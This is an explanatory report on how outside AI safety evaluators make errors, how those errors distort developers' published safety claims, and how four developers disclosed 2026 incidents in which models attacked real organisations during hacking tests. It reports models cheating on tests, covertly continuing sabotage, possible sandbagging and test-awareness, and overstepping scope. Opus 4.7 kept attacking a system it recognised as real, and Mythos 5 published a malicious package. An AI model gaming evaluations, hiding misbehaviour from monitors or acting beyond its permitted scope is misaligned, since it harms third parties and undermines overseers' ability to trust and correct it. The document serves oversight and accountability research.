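# When an outside AI evaluator gets it wrong: accountability, correction and disclosure for published safety claims

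## What do outside evaluators do, and how does their work enter a developer's safety claims?

Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish safety claims, which are statements about the dangerous things their models can do, how the models behave, and how well the safeguards around them hold. They support these claims mostly with tests that their own staff run, but they also cite outside evaluators, other organisations that test a model or review the developer's safety evidence, sometimes for pay. Citing an outside evaluator makes a claim more credible, but a flaw in the evaluator's work can make the claim wrong even if nobody at the developer made a mistake.

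Most safety claims appear in system cards or risk reports. In a system card, which accompanies a new model, the developer reports its tests and safety findings. In a risk report, which comes out periodically, the developer explains why it thinks the risk from its models is acceptable. According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), Anthropic's policy is that a risk report should cover the ways a model could cause harm, the evidence about its capabilities, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains.

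Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the model's written reasoning and its actions. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most the model can do. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, so OpenAI's own framework, according to Samadi, treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on the model's ability. The usual cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), testers gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and set it 63 challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, scored 96.7%.

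### Who the evaluators are

Irregular, a security laboratory, writes hacking tests and runs them on models before release. It works as a contractor that supplies the developer with expertise, although OpenAI calls it a testing partner. It ran three sets of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved all 22 challenges in one set but only 19 of 197 in another, where the task was to find unknown flaws in current software and hardware, so a hacking score means little unless the reader knows which tasks it covers. Developers also use Irregular's tools. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* reports that Anthropic used SOLVE, Irregular's framework for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A flaw in SOLVE could therefore affect a system card even if Irregular ran none of the tests.

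Apollo Research studies whether a model might deceive its users or pursue hidden aims. It also looks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not drop.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit funded by donations, is the main example of an unpaid evaluator. METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. It runs its own tests and also reviews what developers have written. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report. Testing and reviewing expose different mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that repeating a test can reveal errors in how it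 was first run, while a review of the test's design cannot. A reviewer who reads a developer's argument closely may well find a weak inference in it, but has little chance of finding an internet connection that somebody left open by accident.

Governments have their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work on GPT-5.6 Sol included simulated network attacks and tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI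 versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, and an error in that testing might never become public.

Outside evaluators all depend on the developer for access, and the developer often decides how much time they get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

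### From a test run to a headline

One case shows how a test leads to a public claim. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

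METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored runs with "cheating", in which the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to mark such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them leaves no data for several informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement.

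METR nevertheless assessed the model's danger in its report, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. From these it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It added that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR disclosed that the conclusion of its independent evaluation rested partly on OpenAI's own numbers, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. This approval requirement is close to a redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication.

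In the 9 July version of the system card, OpenAI summarised METR's work in a paragraph and linked to the full report. The summary fairly reports the main point, that METR did not regard the time horizon as robust, and mentions that METR drew on material from OpenAI. But it omits the three estimates, including the one above 270 hours that results from one way of scoring. OpenAI instead explains the cheating as a possible side effect of training the model to follow instructions and persist.

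The gap is larger between METR's judgement and the claim at the front of the card, where OpenAI states that no GPT-5.6 model reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's judgement covered only Critical, the level above High. A model can reach High without reaching Critical, as OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol does for cybersecurity, so METR's finding is not enough to support the claim. OpenAI also ran five tests of its own to support it, one of which asked the models to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. But METR's verdict appears at the end of the same chapter, and a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation that the model is below High.

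Samadi explains that, under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test results together with other evidence, and a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A finding of "below High" removes that requirement for the category in question. Outsiders had little opportunity to object, because METR's report is dated 26 June, the same day that OpenAI began a limited launch to what it called trusted partners, according to R&D World.

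News stories also lost details, but in the opposite direction. METR's statement about cheating covered only detected cheating, among public models METR had evaluated, on one harness, and METR added that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* dropped these limits in its headline, which reported more cheating than "any model before it". R&D World wrote that METR could not produce a number, but METR had produced three and did not endorse any of them.

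Forkast's reporting of a UK AISI result was more misleading. The institute placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way, and the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases it did so covertly, reasoning about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user. Covert sabotage therefore occurred in fewer than one run in a hundred. When the test did not begin with sabotage under way, UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage. Forkast gave the 76% in a sentence without the 1%, so a reader could conclude that the model usually engages in covert sabotage.

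Some of this is unavoidable because each document is shorter than the one it draws on. Samadi found the same thing within a single page of an older OpenAI system card. GPT-4o "marginally" crossed into medium risk for persuasion in text and stayed at low risk in voice, but it received the label "Medium", which is what people repeat. Readers also can't always go back to the evaluator's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, system cards often omitted the methods of outside tests, and developers sometimes did not name the evaluators.

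### Errors, limits and disagreements

A critic who calls an evaluation wrong may mean one of several things, not all of which call for the same response. Here, an error is a departure from what the evaluator meant to do or from what its data support. It can be in a setting, a score or an inference.

A misconfiguration is a setting in the test environment that goes against the test's intended design. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems with live internet access. In a UK AISI exercise that OpenAI describes, the testers opened the internet on purpose so that the model could look for its own tools, as a real attacker would. That access was a design choice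 rather than a misconfiguration, even if one thinks it was a bad choice.

Errors in scores are harder to notice. OpenAI dropped one of its older self-improvement tests after a review showed that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. Such problems make a model look weaker than it is. Inferences can also be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common failures in safety arguments includes treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. Concluding from METR's report alone that GPT-5.6 Sol is below High would also be an error of inference.

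A known limit in an evaluation is different from an error. Irregular concedes in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that capture-the-flag challenges were often unrealistic, and UK AISI cautions that its simulated networks are smaller and simpler than those of real companies. Sometimes evaluators lack time or access. Before GPT-5.5 was released, UK AISI could not verify that OpenAI's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The evaluator did nothing wrong in any of these cases, and the proper remedy is to state the limit next to the result. If a developer then omits the limit and claims more than the test supports, the developer is responsible for the error.

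In other disputes, both sides accept the facts but judge them differently. METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based its view of Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Whether 16 opinions are enough is a fair question. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported its model's misbehaviour, but the critic at Transformer plainly disagreed in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Disputes like these call for a published reply, because a dated notice won't settle them.

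Only an error calls for a correction in the strict sense, which is a dated public notice of what was wrong in an earlier statement, what replaces it and which conclusions change. If none of the result is sound, the evaluator retracts it and tells readers to stop relying on it. Whether a problem is an error or a limit can depend on whether the evaluator noticed it. METR caught cheating in its test runs and published the resulting uncertainty, so the cheating counts as a limit on the measurement. If METR had missed the cheating and scored those runs as honest successes, its published number would have been false and it would have needed to publish a correction.

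## Which evaluator errors can make a safety claim wrong, and by how much?

In tests of dangerous abilities, errors that lower the score do the most damage to a safety claim. Developers usually claim that a model is below some threshold of dangerous ability, and an error that hides part of the ability can make that claim false. An error that raises the score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. In tests of safeguards or honesty, a high score is the reassuring result, so errors that raise the score do the most damage.

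OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards that evaluators should check for: reward hacking (gaining credit through a shortcut, which METR and UK AISI call cheating), refusals, contamination (leaked tasks or answers), broken problems and sandbagging. OpenAI treats elicitation separately, as a matter of fitting the setup to the claim. To claim that a model lacks an ability, testers need the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build, whereas to compare models they need to test them under the same conditions. The list omits mistakes in the statistical analysis, and it mentions faulty environments mainly where they make a task unsolvable.

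### Too little elicitation

A model can show an ability only if the test gives it what it needs, such as working tools and enough tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If testers provide less than a real attacker would have, the score understates the danger.

UK AISI measured how the token budget affects AI models' performance on two simulated networks for practising cyber attacks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One network required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at several budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. Performance grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase produced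 roughly the same gain, and UK AISI saw no plateau. A score at 10 million tokens therefore applies only to that budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget they can test.

The harness can matter just as much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re studied Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Switching the same OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex harness to another, Terminus 2, lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model had the ability but had run out of time. An evaluator who used Terminus 2 with the ordinary limits would have greatly understated what the model could do.

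OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex and gives them guidance on elicitation. This should prevent some errors, but the evaluator then relies on the developer's opinion of how best to run the model.

Refusals also bias a score downward, since a model that declines a hacking task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. Evaluators can count the refusals, but they often need a version with the safeguards removed to learn what the model would have done if it hadn't refused.

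### Broken tasks

If a task lacks a necessary file, or its answer key is wrong, a capable model fails it. The score is then too low, and the transcript may look like an ordinary failure.

The best measured case comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test set, of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians and maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In an early analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% as a conservative estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12,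 which left 338.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose on the corrected problems while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and their repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points with little change in the order. A stable ranking helps people choose between models, but a safety claim depends on whether a score reaches a fixed danger threshold, and the broken tasks had pushed every model's score down.

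A small calculation, purely as an illustration, shows how this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that a developer regards a model as dangerous if it solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. The model can solve 45% of sound tasks, but a third of the tasks are unsolvable. Its score is

0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30, or 30%.

The developer reports in good faith that the model is below the threshold. But a model would have to solve 60% of the sound tasks to score 40% on this test, so every model with a true rate between 40% and 60% is wrongly reported as below the threshold. The calculation assumes that the model would also solve 45% of the broken tasks if they were repaired. If the broken tasks were also the hardest, the error would be smaller.

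### Cheating and leaked answers

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the runs initially scored as successful would have given a time horizon of about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR does this review before it publishes, so the lower figure is not a correction, but without the review the published estimate would have been roughly twice as high.

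Six hours is not necessarily the model's true level either, since a model marked as failing a task because it took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Correcting for cheating can therefore turn an overestimate into an underestimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate so much that METR endorsed none of the results.

Models often try to cheat in evaluations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempts of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most attempts matter little to the score if reviewers catch them. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It found two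 quicker checks unreliable. When asked, models that had tried to cheat described their action as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning.

Graders sometimes give credit for the wrong behavior. In one test, CAISI asked GPT-4o to bring down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader awarded the point because it checked only whether the server was down. The test was supposed to measure skill at exploiting known flaws, so this success can't support a claim about that skill, even if an attacker would be happy with the outcome.

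A leaked answer has the same effect as cheating, even if no rule forbade the model to look it up. CAISI searched its old logs from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises taken from past competitions, and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge using a solution it found online, and one in which o3 had. CAISI also found an answer left in a configuration file that the models could open. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, o3 looked up a later version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks. None of these counts would change a headline score much, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

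Leaks into training data are harder to find because they leave no web search in the transcript. METR (2026) compared time horizons on all its tasks with those on its private tasks alone. For most models the results differed by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of public tasks in AI research. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and the model did well on other tasks of that type, so METR regards the scores as legitimate.

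That is probably right, so the 40% drop can't be used to measure leakage and may only show how much a few tasks can influence an estimate. But METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for the part it could not inspect.

### Models that notice the test

If a model recognises a test, it may hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. Either would make it look safer than it is. So far, there is stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that they behave differently when they do.

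Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of those samples, according to OpenAI, Apollo's reviewers found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. This makes the high scores less reassuring, because a model that suspects a test for sandbagging has an obvious reason not to sandbag there. The experiment doesn't provide an estimate of the bias, since the scores did not fall.

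GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned a good deal about its test environment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less than this one, since they may have learned to evade detection. A clean test result could then mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehavior better, and more runs of the same test would not show which.

### Misconfigured environments

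The direction of this error depends on the setting. Too little memory makes a model look weaker than it is. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, its system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings with the same model and harness, and the model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest.

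Not all of those points reflect an error. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model try methods that needed more memory, which made it a different test. Chance alone can move a score almost as much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. A memory fault of this size would rarely overturn a safety claim unless the model was already close to the threshold.

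An internet connection left open by mistake, as in Irregular's tests, can expose answers and let a model act on systems outside the test. A faulty task can also provoke the bad behaviour that an evaluator then reports. UK AISI once set a model a hacking task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The model persisted and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to break into the institute's own evaluation systems.

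UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from July 2026, to which a similar error contributed. Models took actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, and some of those actions were aimed at real people. UK AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, but in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the model also broke the rules in some runs with adequate instructions. An error like this can lower the ability score and raise the apparent rate of misbehaviour at the same time, so a developer who cites the score would underestimate the risk, while a critic who cites the misbehaviour rate would overestimate it.

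### METR's corrections to its own figures

An evaluator can run every test properly and still publish a wrong number. METR's time horizons come from a curve fitted to each model's successes and failures. In METR's formula, the probability that a model completes a task is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is exactly one half.

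Until March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly penalized large values of β (a technique called regularization), which made all the curves slightly too flat. Strong models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so few long tasks remain to determine the task length at which their success rate falls to half. A flatter curve reaches that rate at a longer task length, so the estimated horizons for these models were too long. The correction reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records it in a change log under 3 March. Reading transcripts could not have exposed the mistake, because it was introduced after the runs had finished.

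METR (2026) had already revised its figures in January. It removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. It also added 73 tasks and moved to new testing software. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These changes reflect repairs, new material and random variation, so we cannot tell from them how much the faulty tasks alone had distorted the old results.

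METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so they are much wider than a 20% mistake. They reflect chance variation in tasks and runs, though, and don't allow for a fault that shifts all the strongest models the same way. They also leave out errors in the human times, which METR had measured for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated for the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a limit of the test, unlike the penalty on β, which was an error that METR corrected.

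### What an evaluator can find alone

Evaluators control their tasks, graders, settings and analysis code, and can check all of these without a developer's help, but they may still miss many problems. Epoch AI underestimated the errors in the FrontierMath answer keys even though it could inspect the keys the whole time, and CAISI found the leaked solutions only after it built a tool to search for them.

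Rare faults are especially hard to find by reading transcripts. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a fault shows in 1 run out of 10,000. The probability of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen transcripts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

If a fault appears in about 1 in 10,000 transcripts, someone who reads 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires reading about 30,000, even if the reader recognises the fault every time. One METR time-horizon evaluation consists of roughly 1,000 runs, so METR would probably miss such a fault even if it read all of them. Automated monitors can read far more, but they also make mistakes, and UK AISI treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds.

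Looking for the cause of an error is often better than looking for its effects. An open internet connection is present in every run, even if a model uses it in only one of 10,000, so a tester can find it before the first run by trying to reach an outside website.

Repeating somebody else's test can also reveal some errors. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on eight models and compared its scores with the developers' own. All eight pairs of scores agreed within statistical error. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This is decent evidence that developers rarely inflate their scores on that benchmark. It is weak evidence that the questions themselves are sound, since two testers who use the same wrong answer key will still agree.

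For other errors the evaluator needs something that only the developer has.

| Error | Usual effect on a score for dangerous ability | What the evaluator can check alone | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little elicitation | Too low | Whether the score still rises with a larger budget | Advice on the best setup, and a version without refusals |
| Broken tasks | Too low | Files, answer keys and graders | Nothing |
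| Cheating | Too high | The model's actions in each run | Full written reasoning, where the developer hides it |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Web searches, and scores on private tasks | Records of the training data |
| Awareness of the test | Too low, if the model holds back | Whether scores change with the model's incentives | Full written reasoning, and records of behaviour outside tests |
| Misconfigured environment | Either | Network access, memory and prompts | Records of faults in the service that runs the model |
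| Mistaken analysis | Either | Code and data | Nothing |

Evaluators' access to a model's reasoning varies. UK AISI lacked full access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of the part of its cheating analysis that relied on reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw reasoning, a version of the model without some of the usual restrictions, a guide to the harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk, but it still could not establish whether training was teaching models to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release test because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

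## What went wrong in the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations, and how did each party report it?

From April 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that their models had instructions saying they had no internet access. The connection was in fact open, which Anthropic discovered only in late July.

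According to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular is a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the account Irregular published in mid-August, reports that the company typically runs thousands of simulations on several models before a release and has about 48 to 72 hours to do it. One of its exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's production database, the live database that the business runs on. Irregular's engineers invented a company for the exercise and gave the model its name and the target's addresses inside Irregular's own network. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but this one matched a real, little-known web domain. The match could do harm only if the internet connection was open, because a model that looked for the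 target by name could then end up attacking a stranger's website.

### What Anthropic found

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach was separate from Irregular's tests, but it led Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began reviewing transcripts on Thursday 23 July, saw signs of internet use and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account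 on 30 July.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The three incidents took place in six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems. It gave no figure for runs in which a model went online without breaking into anything, so the fraction doesn't measure how common the fault was.

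Anthropic considers the first incident the most serious. It involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the invented company name that matched a real one. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials, such as passwords and keys, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this recognition did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two runs, it then reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

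The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. Inside the simulation, the model found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. After considerable effort to open an account, it published a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of these belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

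Early in this run, the model correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned roughly 9,000 other targets online. It broke into one company's application. Later it found that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

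All three models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public products, which according to Anthropic would have blocked this behaviour. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. It argued that a model that has been told it is offline may be reasonable in treating whatever it meets as simulated. That argument works fairly well for the research model, which stopped when the evidence changed, but badly for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real system and carried on. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour. Six weeks later, it revised its explanation and reported a fourth incident.

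The notice also leaves the cause of the open connection unclear. Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, but doesn't explain who misunderstood what. Irregular may have meant to close the connection and failed to. Or it may have built the exercise with internet access, which it considers essential for some realistic tests, while Anthropic assumed there was none. Irregular's later promise to document each test's setup with its customers to prevent misunderstandings would fit the second explanation. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since supported the first. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that on 3 November he blamed human error and time pressure, and said Irregular had not set up the isolation as intended. The cause matters for prevention because a network check would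 catch a forgotten setting, while two companies with different ideas of the design need a written specification.

Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would see all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models. It also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week. On 3 August it added a dated correction to the notice, which had misnamed the evaluation in which the Hugging Face breach occurred. The correction does not include either the wrong name or the right one.

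### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI published a notice describing a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website through a basic weakness. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model, date the test or give the number of runs involved. It promised to review, in the coming weeks, how it handles outside testing, including who approves internet access and how evaluators report incidents.

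Meta followed on 5 August with a much less detailed disclosure, which seems to have consisted only of a spokesperson's statements to reporters. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of its models internet access. The model then exploited a security vulnerability at another company. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) points out that Meta did not name the model. The name came from an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, who also said that Muse Spark 1.1 had made changes to the company's internal systems. If that is right, Meta left out the most serious part of the incident.

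A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*) that the company would issue "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". Meta does not appear to have published one. On 7 August the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and asked for a reply by 7 September. Her questions show how little the public knew. She asked when Meta first detected the activity, when it contacted Irregular and the victim, what instructions it gave the model, and whether it had told any federal agency.

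Google, the fourth developer, said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. In one case the model guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two it searched for that name online, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them. Google did not identify the exact model but said it was not its latest. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the services as real, and that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the companies suffered no harm.

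TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, as saying that the three companies "were made aware". Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, without specifying which. This may have been enough for the victims, but an absence of harm is a poor reason for silence about a faulty test, because people outside Google who relied on Irregular's work had an interest in knowing how far the fault had spread. For seven weeks after Anthropic's notice, the public record showed three affected developers when there were four.

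After Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that one faulty test environment is mostly evidence about how developers supervise a supplier, whereas four laboratories each losing control of a model would be evidence about what models can do. I think she is largely right about the open connection, but her argument does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped.

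The number of victims remains uncertain. In their first accounts, Anthropic and Google each mention three organisations, and OpenAI and Meta each mention one, for a total of eight. Some of these are probably duplicates, because Irregular acknowledges that models from several customers attacked the same domain. None of the companies has named a victim, so outsiders can't identify the duplicates.

News reports also contained errors. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open and had not "escaped" from anything. Frenkel attributed the Hugging Face breach to Irregular's tests, although OpenAI had said the two were separate. She also wrote that one of Anthropic's models had chosen not to pursue an attack, but it had broken into a company before it stopped.

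### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular was slow to give details. In early August a spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other customers had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

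In its mid-August post, Irregular maintained that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" and that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. It had fixed the problem before Anthropic's notice appeared and made sure the affected parties were notified. It promised more manual review of what models do during tests, a new internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and repeated checks on fictional names, since somebody can register a matching domain at any time.

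Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post gave no total number of incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in it. He noted that it contained no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them, so outside readers could not test any of its statements. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses".

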